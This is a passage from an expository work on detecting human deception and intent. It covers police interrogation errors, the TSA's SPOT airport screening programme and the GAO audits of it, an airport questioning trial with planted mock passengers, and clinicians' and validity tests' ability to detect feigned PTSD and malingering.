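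Detectives had reasons besides demeanour for suspicion in both cases, so we cannot tell how much demeanour contributed. The cases also cannot show how often detectives make such mistakes. They are well known because the detectives were wrong, and there is no matching list of guilty suspects whom detectives distrusted for similar reasons. Other innocent people may still be in prison because their cases left no DNA to test.

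### From suspicion to confession

An experiment with actors shows more clearly that demeanour alone can create suspicion. Vrij and a colleague had earlier found that people of Surinamese origin living in the Netherlands touched and scratched themselves more than white Dutch people in simulated police interviews, whether or not they were lying. They then filmed actors giving different versions of the same interview. When an actor made these movements as often as the Surinamese group typically did, 72% of white Dutch police officers found him suspicious, compared with 41% when he made them as often as the Dutch group typically did. Shy and socially anxious people also tend to look dishonest when they are telling the truth.

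A suspicious interviewer can make an innocent suspect look guiltier. When the suspect denies the crime, the interviewer becomes irritated and moves about more. People tend to mirror each other's movements, so the suspect moves more too, and the interviewer takes this as a sign of lying.

The questions may also become harsher. The Reid manual reserves its confrontational method for suspects whose guilt seems "definite or reasonably certain". Vrij argues that without fingerprints or reliable witnesses, that certainty will probably come from how the suspect behaved in the first interview. In a 2003 study, Kassin and two colleagues found that interrogators who did not believe an innocent person's denials tried even harder to get a confession. Innocent suspects could face tougher questioning than guilty ones because they kept denying the crime.

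A confession then affects how investigators treat the rest of the case. After Deskovic confessed, the police stopped investigating. Prosecutors argued that hairs found on Correa's body, which did not match Deskovic's, came from the medical examiner and an assistant, but chose not to test either person. They also told the jury that Deskovic knew things only the killer could have known. Since he was innocent, Snyder and colleagues conclude that the police must either have given him those details or spread them around the school and the town by asking questions. His knowledge of the crime therefore seemed to be independent support for the confession, even though it came from the investigation itself.

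### Why officers rarely learn of their mistakes

To learn from their judgements, officers would need feedback that is frequent, reliable and immediate, according to Vrij. Police work seldom provides it.

The feedback police do get can also be wrong. After Deskovic confessed, a jury convicted him, and in 1994 an appeal court called the evidence against him "overwhelming". Anyone who had distrusted him in 1989 would have had good reason to think they were right. The mistake was established almost 17 years after the murder, far too late to help a detective learn how he had misread the crying teenager.

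Vrij suggests that customs officers could get better feedback on their judgements by stopping travellers at random, deciding whether each one is smuggling, and then searching the luggage. Detectives have no comparable way to check, within minutes of an interview, whether a suspect told the truth.

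## Airport screening for hostile intent

Airport screeners who look for hostile intent have even less chance than detectives to learn whether they were right, because a passenger planning an attack may have no evidence of it in their luggage, and attackers are so rare that most screeners will never meet one. The United States nevertheless spent about $200 million a year on officers who watched passengers' behaviour for signs of hostile intent.

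The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme in 2003. The goal, according to TSA's strategic plan, was to identify passengers whose behaviour indicated "mal-intent". The first trials, in New England, examined whether airports could run the programme, not whether it found dangerous people. TSA introduced it at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007, and by 2012 about 3,000 "behavior detection officers" were working at 176. By then it had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

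### How SPOT worked

Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and exchanging a few words with passengers. TSA estimated that observing a passenger took less than 30 seconds, and in its planning documents it assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. The officers had a list of 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, each worth a set number of points, and were supposed to count only behaviour that was unusual for that checkpoint.

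A passenger whose points reached a threshold was given a pat-down and had their belongings searched. This took 13 minutes on average, during which the officers made casual conversation and kept adding points. If the total reached a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police. The police could question the passenger, check for a criminal record and make an arrest, or they could decide not to come.

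Officers differed greatly in how often they referred passengers for this extra screening. They averaged 1.6 referrals per 160 hours of work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers whose records GAO examined took part in no referrals over two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else. TSA suggested that airports have different kinds of passengers, which may be part of the reason. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently, and TSA had never measured whether two officers watching the same passenger would award the same points.

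In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They referred about 8,700 of those to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest included forged documents, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but they could not document the number and rarely, if ever, heard what those agencies had found. In three cases that TSA offered as examples, the passengers were carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash, and the police let them fly.

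### The comparison with random selection

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a study of SPOT's validity in April 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected for their behaviour with 71,589 selected at random, at 43 airports over 11 months. The study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had forged documents, if they had serious prohibited or illegal items, or if the police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes the study used.

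Random selection is a sensible comparison because it shows how many such people officers would find by chance. But the comparison is fair only if officers treat both groups the same way after selecting them, and GAO found that they did not.

One reason was the points system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger needs 5 points for a search and 8 for a call to the police. Someone selected for their behaviour starts the search with at least 5 points and needs at most 3 more, while someone selected at random starts with few or none and may need all 8. The passengers selected for their behaviour were therefore more likely to meet a police officer, who could then arrest them. All the randomly selected passengers whom police arrested had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items. Most of those arrested after being selected for their behaviour did not. Police arrested them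 for things like drunkenness, disorderly conduct and outstanding warrants, which come to light only if an officer looks them up.

GAO concluded that these differences may have greatly inflated SPOT's advantage in arrests. It described the advantage on the other outcomes as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a lowest ratio of 4 unless those outcomes were so rare that even a fourfold difference amounted to very few passengers.

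The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected. They may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully because they did not expect to find anything. The contractor who ran the study trained the officers to search everyone identically, but could not ensure that they did. A member of the study's advisory panel suggested having some officers select the passengers and others search them, which would have avoided the problem.

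The timing of the selections also differed between the groups. TSA began with 24 airports and, more than seven months later, added 18 others after realising that it was not collecting enough random selections. As a result, 61% of the random selections took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the selections for behaviour. People who fly in August differ from those who fly in February, so the season could explain part of any difference between the groups.

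Some passengers in the random group weren't chosen randomly. At one airport, officers thought of a number, such as seven, and picked the seventh passenger. Local officials at various airports exempted types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. GAO thought some of the exempted passengers may have been lower-risk than average. If so, the random group was riskier than the travelling public, and this error made SPOT look worse than it was. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such problems, nine of them in the last two months.

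Another part of the study examined SPOT's indicators, using records of 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010. It reported that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with high-risk outcomes. When GAO analysed the full data, it found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. Neither result is reliable, because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger and included only people whom officers had already referred. A passenger who showed one sign needed fewer others to reach the referral threshold, so a sign unrelated to risk could easily appear more common among low-risk passengers.

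A random control group can also mislead if it differs in appearance from the group selected for behaviour. GAO describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which it does not name. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to face further questioning by airport security. But the two groups also looked different, so the researchers compared the first group with passengers matched for physical attributes, and the difference in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the original result "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour. The sample was small, and appearance may also have influenced security staff when they decided whom to question further. The 2011 study of SPOT did not include a matched comparison of this kind.

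Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, including at least one at each of the four airports it visited, said they had seen colleagues choose passengers by race, national origin or appearance. The other 20 said they had not. The SPOT database did not record passengers' race, so nobody could use it to check whether this had happened.

### Arrests as a substitute for intent

Even a perfectly run comparison would not have measured how well SPOT detected attackers. Researchers could not count how many attackers it had caught, so they counted people who had broken some other rule. In 2001, an inspector at Orlando turned away al-Kahtani, a potential hijacker. His documents looked genuine, his belongings contained nothing suspicious, and nobody arrested him, so the 2011 study's definitions would class him as a low-risk passenger and the inspector's suspicion as a false alarm.

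The opposite error, which is probably far more common, is to treat success at picking out drunk passengers or smugglers as good evidence that officers can pick out attackers. Picking out a drunk passenger shows only that the officer can recognise drunkenness. If officers could not pick out smugglers, there would be little reason to think they could pick out attackers. But success with smugglers is weak evidence of success with attackers, who have different things to hide and may behave differently. A passenger with drugs in her bag may be visibly afraid of a search, while someone planning an attack may have rehearsed the journey and be carrying nothing illegal.

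JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, had raised this objection in a 2008 report for the Department of Defense on detecting deception and intent. According to GAO, JASON criticised studies that treated catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists. It also objected to explaining behaviour after the fact. If an officer notices a man fidgeting and then finds drugs on him, that doesn't show that guilt made him fidget. He might have fidgeted anyway, and the officer will soon forget the other people who fidgeted and had no drugs.

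TSA recognised the gap. Its 2012 plan for measuring SPOT's performance included the relationship between "high-risk outcomes" and actual terrorists or hostile intent, but TSA described this measure as qualitative and did not expect anyone to measure it precisely.

### The department's defence

GAO recommended limiting SPOT's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that the indicators worked. The Department of Homeland Security refused, saying that the flaws in the 2011 study were too small to overturn the study's conclusion and that GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical techniques. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis using the same techniques, then extended it to the full data.

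The department also argued that most published research concerns trivial lies told in laboratories, and that its own more relevant studies were unpublished for security reasons. The first point has some merit, since police officers have detected lies more accurately in real suspects than in students. But GAO had considered studies of high-stakes lies and read research the department supplied, including a classified review. Unpublished studies are a weak basis for a programme of this size because outside researchers cannot check them. Maria Hartwig told the House Science Committee in 2011 that the research did not support SPOT's premise.

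The department argued that SPOT officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, not for lies or terrorists, and sent people who showed these emotions for a closer search. If so, the 54% average for lie detection is not relevant. In support, the department quoted a 2008 report by the National Research Council, which found that the scientific evidence linking behaviour to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and "nonexistent for highly complex states". The quotation left out the report's example of a highly complex state, which, as GAO points out, was holding terrorist intent.

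This defence holds only if officers can recognise unusual fear in a queue and unusually frightened passengers are more likely than others to be dangerous. JASON found no compelling evidence that human observers could recognise such fear from a distance in working conditions. On whether it signals danger, Scientific American's *Airport security* quotes JASON's conclusion that "no scientific evidence exists to support the detection or inference of future behavior". Passengers may also look tense because they are afraid of flying, late for a connection or used to being stopped by the police.

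The review *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* describes experiments in which law enforcement officers and untrained observers watched people who might be hiding something. Both groups were poor at telling whether the object was a firearm, an unstable device or a handkerchief, even though someone carrying an unstable device has good reason to move differently from someone carrying a handkerchief.

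TSA also calculated that SPOT was worth its cost. It took the officers' effectiveness from the 2011 study and assumed that, without SPOT, there would be damage on the scale of the September 11 attacks, or $50 billion, every year. Against losses that large, almost any ability to detect attackers would justify spending $200 million a year, but the calculation assumed that the officers had some ability.

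### What became of SPOT

In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported evidence for its indicators. TSA cut the list from 94 indicators to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research but presented none of their own. Of the 20 that reported original research, five fell short of accepted standards, 12 did not apply to the indicators they were meant to support, and only three provided valid evidence.

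The three valid sources supported eight of TSA's 36 behavioural indicators, leaving 28 with no valid evidence. Those 28 could still be useful, since researchers may not have tested them properly. The indicators included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are, and few researchers have had reason to study either in an airport queue. But TSA had been using behavioural indicators for more than a decade, and it chose the sources itself.

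TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behavior detection officer. It moved about 2,660 people into ordinary screening, according to GAO. TSA officials said that GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for reducing the number of officers.

Under Quiet Skies, a related programme that lasted longer, undercover air marshals followed selected passengers and noted behaviour such as how close they stood to the boarding area (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*). It cost about $200 million a year, according to the House Oversight Committee (2025). Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it in June 2025. The department said that the programme had become politicised, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) disputed, and that it had never prevented a terrorist attack. The second complaint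 is weaker than it sounds because attackers are so rare that even an excellent programme might never encounter one, and if it did deter or divert an attacker, people might never find out.

### A trial with planted passengers

One way round this problem is to send people with something to hide through real checkpoints. TSA's 2012 plan proposed a version of this, but the agency had not yet collected the data. The British psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando did this at several international airports, using mock passengers who lied about their backgrounds.

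Ormerod and Dando watched airport security staff at work in 2008. In one conversation, recorded in slides from a talk they gave, an agent stopped a young student and asked what his father did. The student said that his father had goods and moved them around. "Import and export," the agent suggested, and the student agreed. The agent was interested in nuclear proliferation and had stopped the student thinking he might be Korean. The student was Chinese. Ormerod and Dando concluded that agents should avoid explaining away their own suspicions and should test what passengers tell them.

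Their method, controlled cognitive engagement, uses unexpected questions in a three-minute interview. The agent begins with friendly conversation, to put the passenger at ease and to learn how they normally talk. The agent then asks an open question to commit the passenger to a claim about themselves, and follows up with a question they should be able to answer if the claim is true. For example, a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford might have to explain how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. The agent looks for a change in behaviour, such as a chatty passenger suddenly having little to say. After three rounds of questions, the agent either clears the passenger or sends them for more checks.

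Ormerod and Dando (2015) report the trial in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, and Bower gives more details of the design in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. The researchers randomly chose 79 of 162 security agents for two weeks of training in the new method, and all but two passed. The other 83 agents kept asking scripted questions while looking for suspicious signs. Over eight months, mock passengers tried to get past both groups, with about one mock passenger for every 1,000 genuine ones. They had a week to prepare and received about $95 for taking part, or twice that if they fooled the agent. The trial was double-blind, so agents did not know who the mock passengers were, whereas the officers in the SPOT study knew how every passenger had been selected.

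*Aviation security by consent* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reports a separate survey at Heathrow, based on recordings of 120 genuine passengers, half interviewed by each method. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | Testing the account | Looking for suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mock passengers detected | 66% | Under 5% |
| Genuine passengers judged deceptive | Under 1% | Under 1% |
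| Questions asked (Heathrow average) | 10 | 27 |
| Words spoken by the passenger (Heathrow average) | 203 | 26 |
| Pieces of information revealed (Heathrow average) | 18 | 1 |

Accounts of the trial differ on some details. The researchers' slides give detection rates of 63% in one month and 74% in another, while the University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* gives 72%. The 204 mock passengers may have been the total or the number who faced each method. The second seems more likely, because Bower reports that agents looking for suspicious signs stopped only ten, which is just under 5% of 204. The gap between the methods is very large in every account.

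Agents reached 66% while still stopping passengers selectively. If both methods flagged the same share of honest passengers, the new method's d′ was about 2 higher, whatever that share was. At 1%, its d′ was about 2.7, more than ten times the laboratory average. The researchers do not know how many of the flagged genuine passengers were lying, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. But with one liar per 1,000 passengers, a false alarm rate of 1% would still mean stopping about 15 honest people for each liar caught, and attackers are far rarer than one in 1,000.

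The suspicious-signs interview was a weak baseline. Most of its questions needed only a one-word answer, and frequent flyers sometimes replied before the agent had finished asking. With 26 words and one piece of information, an agent has very little to judge. One passenger interviewed this way said, "I could have been lying and how would he know". The trial therefore shows that the new method beats the interview airlines were using, but not how much of the gain came from testing people's accounts rather than from getting them to talk or from two weeks of fresh training. This is still the relevant comparison for airlines, because in 2020 US rules still required the suspicious-signs interview for passengers flying to the United States on American carriers. Passengers also preferred the new method, rating it 4.5 out of 5 for enjoyment, compared with 3.1 for the old one.

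The psychologist Mark Frank, quoted by Bower, raises the familiar objection that the stakes were low. The mock passengers knew they would not go to prison if caught, so they may have shown none of the fear that the other agents were looking for. Because the researchers recorded only sound, nobody can check whether the agents missed visible signs. A defender of behavioural indicators can therefore reasonably say that the trial did not test them at their best. Ormerod and Dando also have a commercial interest in the result, since they market the method through their own company.

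The trial's ground truth is much better than SPOT's because the researchers knew exactly who was lying. But the lies were about the passengers' backgrounds, and none of the passengers intended harm. The method should work against an attacker who travels under a false identity or invents a reason for the trip. An attacker who truthfully claims to have studied at Oxford could answer the question about the railway station as easily as any other former student.

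## Clinicians and feigned illness

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is especially easy to feign because the diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient says. If a patient reports nightmares, only the patient knows whether they happen. A doctor cannot check the report with a factual question, as an airport agent can when asking a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford about the town.

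Rosen and Phillips (2004), in *A Cautionary Lesson from Simulated Patients*, point out that clinicians also have good reason to accept complaints at face value, because doctors and patients have to work together. They worry that if a patient says he has nightmares and the same doctor testifies in court that he "suffers from nightmares", the jury may mistake the patient's own report for a medical finding.

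Doctors seldom learn that a patient has fooled them, because the patient has no reason to confess later and can fake a recovery as well as symptoms. Yet feigning is fairly common. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of people admitted to it, often for something minor like a headache. The same paper gives estimates of malingering from about 5% of patients in ordinary clinics to over 50% in some forensic settings, where people are assessed for a court or a claim.

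### Malingering, factitious illness and exaggeration

Malingerers feign illness for an outside reward, but some people feign it without one. *A Systematic Approach to the Detection of False PTSD* distinguishes malingerers, who fake PTSD to get a disability pension, from people who fake it because they want others to see them as a victim or a war hero. Psychiatrists call the second kind factitious. A clinician may also mistake another genuine disorder for PTSD without anyone having deceived them.

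Malingerers can be ill too. Someone with a real back injury may overstate the pain to win more compensation, or blame a car accident for pain that began years earlier. Other people exaggerate without realising it. Patients with functional neurological disorder describe their symptoms honestly, but the symptoms do not fit the objective findings, so a poor fit is weak evidence of lying.

To call someone a malingerer, a clinician has to judge the person's intent as well as their symptoms. Tests that detect feigning may not reveal intent. In an experiment reported in *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology*, some people feigned illness for an outside reward and others feigned it without one. A widely used questionnaire, the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), could not distinguish the two groups (an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5).

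The official guidance is not much better. DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, advises clinicians to consider malingering when a patient is involved in a legal case, has complaints that objective findings do not support, cooperates poorly or has antisocial personality disorder. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least half of forensic patients show two or more of these features. Citing other research, *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) gives the share of malingerers caught by the manual's criteria as 13.6% to 20.1%, and the share of people wrongly accused as 79.9% to 86.4%. But the two ranges add up to 100%, so both are probably shares of the people the criteria flagged. If so, at least about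 four in five of those people were not malingering.

### Actors in the clinic

Researchers can be certain who is feigning if they send healthy people to a clinic with invented symptoms. In a 2002 study, Hickling and colleagues sent six actors to a clinic that specialised in PTSD, and the clinicians accepted all six as genuine. The researchers then told the clinicians that some of their patients were feigning. According to Niesten and colleagues, the clinicians then identified 50% of the actors but also misjudged 57% of the genuine patients as feigning. After the warning, the clinicians were far more suspicious but no better than chance at telling actors from patients (a d′ of about −0.2).

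The 50% figure represents only three of six actors, so it could easily have been 33% or 67%. The first result, that a prepared actor can get past specialists, is more solid because a few successes are enough to show it.

Rosen and Phillips found 12 other studies in which simulated patients visited doctors who had some way of reporting their suspicions. The doctors detected between 0% and 25% of the simulated patients. Most of these studies reported only how many simulators the doctors caught, so they can't separate skill at detection from a general tendency to suspect patients. A 1988 study by Gordon and colleagues was an exception, because its 54 junior hospital doctors saw both genuine patients and six people trained to complain of a cough, a headache or frequent urination.

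| Doctor's judgement | Simulated visits flagged (of 233) | Genuine visits flagged (of 477) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" a simulator | 22 (9%) | 10 (2%) | 0.7 |
| At least "probably" a simulator | 56 (24%) | 45 (9%) | 0.6 |

The d′ values, calculated from these counts, are more than twice the average of 0.24 in laboratory experiments on lying. The doctors missed three quarters of the simulated patients largely because they were reluctant to accuse anyone. With a d′ of 0.6 and a threshold midway between the two groups, they would have caught about 62% of the simulated patients but also suspected 38% of the genuine ones. For a doctor in an emergency department, missing a few simulated patients is better than suspecting so many genuine ones. However, there were only six simulated patients, so the d′ may depend on how well those six could act.

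Health researchers now often use unannounced simulated patients to measure the quality of care, and sometimes ask the staff afterwards whether they suspected anyone. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most studies in poorer countries, staff correctly suspected 5% or fewer of these patients. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) covered 128 articles, but 48 of them gave no information about detection.

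These low rates mostly reflect how rarely clinicians think of deception when nothing prompts them to. A simulated patient with diarrhoea or a cold has no obvious reason to lie, while a real malingerer may want a pension or a drug, and asking about that can give a doctor grounds for suspicion. Simulated patients also rarely return for a second visit. Repeated visits might help a doctor detect a malingerer, but Rosen and Phillips knew of no study showing that they do.

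Biegańska-Banaś, Banaś and colleagues (2023) had six professional diagnosticians interview 60 people who reported stress symptoms after traffic accidents, under conditions like those of a damages claim. Thirty had possibly been through a traumatic accident, and the other 30 were malingerers who had never experienced a traumatic event. The diagnosticians did not diagnose PTSD significantly less often in the malingerers, and they recognised some symptoms more often in that group. They used a standard diagnostic interview, which asks about each symptom in turn, so anyone who gives the right answers can qualify for the diagnosis.

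Clinicians may be almost unable to tell a well-prepared performance from real illness. In one experiment, two actors copied recorded interviews with two depressed patients, and four experienced raters tried to tell which interviews were real. They were right 7 times out of 16, and were as confident when wrong as when right. The actors were mental health professionals who had studied the recordings, so few malingerers could match them. But in *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, trainee psychotherapists also found actors with two days of training as authentic as real patients.

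### Rosenhan's hospital study

In the most famous case of planted patients, described by the psychologist David Rosenhan in 1973, healthy volunteers complained of hearing voices and 12 psychiatric hospitals admitted them. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* reports that one diagnosis was bipolar disorder and the rest were schizophrenia, but cautions that psychiatrists then used looser diagnostic criteria. Rosenhan also warned the staff of another hospital to expect impostors. The staff confidently identified 41 of 193 new patients as impostors, though he said he had sent none.

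Later research cast doubt on Rosenhan's account. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan reported that she could trace only one of the seven other volunteers, plus a man who had liked his hospital and whom Rosenhan had dropped from the results. She also found Rosenhan's own medical record, which showed that he had described worse symptoms to the hospital than he reported in the published paper. The study greatly influenced psychiatry, but it is no longer reliable evidence of how accurate psychiatrists are. Even if the whole account were true, it is reasonable to admit a stranger who asks for help with hearing voices, and doing so does not show that a psychiatrist considered whether the stranger was lying and judged wrongly.

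### How validity tests work

Because clinicians' impressions are unreliable, psychologists have developed validity tests, which rely on most people not knowing what real illness looks like. The SIMS has 75 true-or-false statements about rare or improbable symptoms. A genuine patient will agree with some of them, but a person inventing an illness tends to agree with too many.

Other tests look like difficult tests of memory but are so easy that even people with brain damage usually do well. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one again beside a new drawing and picks the one they saw before. A score below about 45 suggests the patient is not really trying.

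Much lower scores are more revealing. Someone who remembers nothing at all has to guess, and will get about 25 of the 50 right. Suppose a man who says an accident destroyed his memory gets only 15 right. The probability of guessing throughout and doing that badly is

P(15 or fewer right) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. That is about 1 in 300. For a score of 10 or less, it is about 1 in 84,000. The likeliest explanation is that he recognised many of the drawings and chose the other one on purpose. In other words, he needed a working memory to do so badly.

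A score of 40 is much harder to interpret. It is too high for someone with no memory and lower than most people with brain damage would get, but the patient could have been tired, distracted or unwilling. This problem is more common, because most people who feign do not score below chance. Even a score of 10 shows only that the patient gave wrong answers deliberately, not whether he wanted money or wanted to be a patient.

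As with any judgement, the error rates depend on the cut-off. On the Amsterdam Short-Term Memory test (maximum score 90), a cut-off of 85 identifies 91% of people told to feign but wrongly flags nearly 12% of honest ones. Lowering it to 82 reduces the false alarms to 2% but identifies only 77% of the feigners. Both cut-offs give a d′ of at least 2.5, about ten times the laboratory average for people judging lies.

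The meaning of a failed test also depends on how common malingering is among the people tested. If a test catches 90% of malingerers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, 90% of those who fail will be malingering when half the people tested are. In an ordinary clinic where 5% of patients are malingering, that figure falls to 32%. Clinicians can reduce this problem by concluding that a patient is malingering only after the patient fails more than one test. At a forensic practice in Kentucky, 24% of 1,300 people failed at least three validity scales, the standard that researchers there used for malingering.

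### Clinicians' predictions compared with test results

In early studies of unaided judgement, neuropsychologists, who assess the effects of brain injury and disease, saw only a set of ordinary test results. In 1978, ten of them tried to distinguish people feigning a head injury from people who had one, and their accuracy ranged from chance to 20 points above it. In a 1988 study, neuropsychologists saw the results of children and adolescents who had been told to feign, and most concluded that the brain was impaired. Without a warning about malingering, none suggested it. Critics objected that real clinicians also interview the patient and read the medical file.

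A later study addressed that objection. At five Dutch hospitals, 31 neuropsychologists read each patient's file and interviewed the patient, then predicted whether the patient would have problems on two validity tests, the SIMS and the Amsterdam memory test. The researchers compared the predictions with the results for 203 patients who passed both tests or failed both.

| | Passed both tests | Failed both tests |
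|---|---|---|
| Clinician predicted no problem | 138 | 14 |
| Clinician predicted some problem | 35 | 16 |

The clinicians were right about 76% of the patients. They would have been right about 85% if they had predicted that everyone would pass. They expected problems in 51 patients, but 35 of them passed both tests.

The clinicians were better than chance at telling which patients would fail. They suspected 16 of the 30 patients who failed (53%) and 20% of those who passed, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. The researchers described the clinicians as performing at chance with the patients who failed, because they predicted only about half of the failures, but this is too harsh because it ignores the lower rate of suspicion among patients who passed. A patient they suspected was roughly twice as likely to fail as the average patient. This makes a clinician's suspicion a fair reason to give a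 test, but it is not accurate enough to replace the test.

The comparison also has a weaker ground truth than the studies with actors. Failing two validity tests is good evidence that a patient's results are unreliable, but nobody knew why these patients failed. The researchers left out 68 patients who passed one test and failed the other, and these may have been the hardest to judge.

Almost three quarters of the neuropsychologists who answered a questionnaire at the end of the Dutch study said they used validity tests only in certain situations, such as when a patient's symptoms seemed odd. In an earlier survey in six European countries, only 12% used them in every or nearly every assessment. Nearly half of the patients who failed the tests in the Dutch study had seemed convincing, and a clinician who tests only patients who seem suspicious would miss such failures.

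Many psychologists are nonetheless confident that they can recognise malingering. In a survey of 57 clinical psychologists and 54 physicians, 73.7% of the psychologists and 22.2% of the physicians said they could "always" or "often" do so. Psychologists were also much more likely to ask patients about outside incentives, such as a lawsuit (70% against 16%). This, along with their greater knowledge of validity tests, may justify some of their confidence. But the survey did not measure either group's accuracy, and psychologists did no better than students in the experiments with staged lies.

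Specialists in legal cases seem less confident. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, 81.3% of 48 forensic physicians said they had few means of detecting feigning with certainty. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because certainty is a much higher standard than "often".

### What a passed test means

Clinicians who do use validity tests may pay attention only to failures. Niesten and colleagues described a patient in stages to 42 psychologists and psychiatrists. He was a 55-year-old asylum seeker with a criminal record who faced having to leave the Netherlands and had begun to report headaches and intrusive memories. He closely matched the DSM's description of a malingerer. The experts then learned, among other things, that he had passed both the SIMS and the Amsterdam memory test.

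Suppose an expert initially thought there was a 50% chance that the man was feigning. If the SIMS catches 90% of feigners and wrongly flags 10% of honest patients, his passing it should reduce that chance to 10%. Passing the second test should reduce it to about 1%, if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. But the experts' suspicion stayed near the middle of the scale. On average across the stages, 48% of the forensic experts and 25% of the other clinicians would have mentioned possible feigning in their report.

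The suspicion score is hard to interpret because it averaged each expert's ratings of how likely feigning was and how confident they felt. An expert who was completely sure the man was honest would score 50, the same as one who chose the midpoint for both ratings. What the experts would have written in their reports is clearer evidence that many remained suspicious.

They may also have had some reason to stay suspicious. The man scored 14 on the SIMS, just under the cut-off of 16, which is less reassuring than a score of 3 would be. Test developers usually set cut-offs to keep false accusations to 10% or less, which lets some feigners pass. This could justify a smaller drop in suspicion, but hardly no drop at all.

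Niesten and colleagues told 92 psychology students about the flaws in the DSM's description and explained why a passed test matters, but the students still judged the case much as earlier participants had.

### Why tests look better on simulators

Most of the high accuracy figures for validity tests come from simulation studies, in which researchers tell some people to fake an illness and others to answer honestly. The researchers therefore know who is faking, but the volunteers have little to gain and have not spent months preparing for a court case. If the honest participants are healthy, the test only has to distinguish feigned illness from good health, whereas a clinician has to distinguish it from real illness.

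The usual cut-off on the SIMS is 16, and Niesten and colleagues give a false alarm rate below 10%. Yet a meta-analysis of 742 patients who were not exaggerating found an average score of 16.1. Unless a few very high scores pulled up that average, a cut-off of 16 would wrongly flag nearly half of such patients. The Dutch researchers used a cut-off of 19 for this reason.

In a known-group study, researchers test real patients or claimants whom they have already classified as honest or as probable malingerers. These people may have real incentives to lie, but the classification can be wrong. Researchers often base it on another malingering test, and if both tests make the same mistakes, the one being evaluated will look more accurate than it is.

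*Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018) reports both a simulation and a known-group comparison in Italian prisons. In the simulation, 35 inmates with no psychiatric history pretended to be mentally ill, and 36 similar inmates answered honestly. The SIMS and scales from two personality questionnaires all separated the two groups. The known-group comparison involved 35 inmates whose mental illness dated from before prison and 22 "suspected malingerers" who were diagnosed only after entering prison. Only the SIMS separated these groups.

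The two questionnaires may have failed either because real malingerers are harder to detect or because the 22 suspects were not malingering. The researchers had selected them partly because they reported few symptoms on a checklist, which would be unusual for a malingerer. The suspects also had nothing to gain from the study and were told to answer honestly. De Marchi and Balboni accept that a late diagnosis and a low score do not prove malingering, but argue that people who start to malinger tend to continue.

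Psychologists developed a formula that used answers to a personality questionnaire to detect feigned illness. They based it on a comparison of genuine patients with people told to feign, some of whom had been prepared for the task. The formula separated these two groups well, but it did no better than chance when researchers tried it in a forensic setting on people they had identified as feigning.

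Tests do not always perform so badly outside simulations. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, a 2025 study, cites research on a newer version of one of these questionnaires that found large effects both in simulations and outside them. The effects shrank to moderate when simulators had been given information that helped them feign. Claimants with a lot of money at stake can look up similar information, so results from unprepared volunteers probably overstate how well the tests work on the people courts and insurers most want to test.

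## Judgements of past intent and predictions of future acts

A man who scores 10 out of 50 on an easy memory test has almost certainly given wrong answers on purpose. Beattey and Fondacaro (2017) point out in *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* that guilt and punishment both depend largely on what a defendant was thinking during a crime, but courts rarely have such direct evidence of it.

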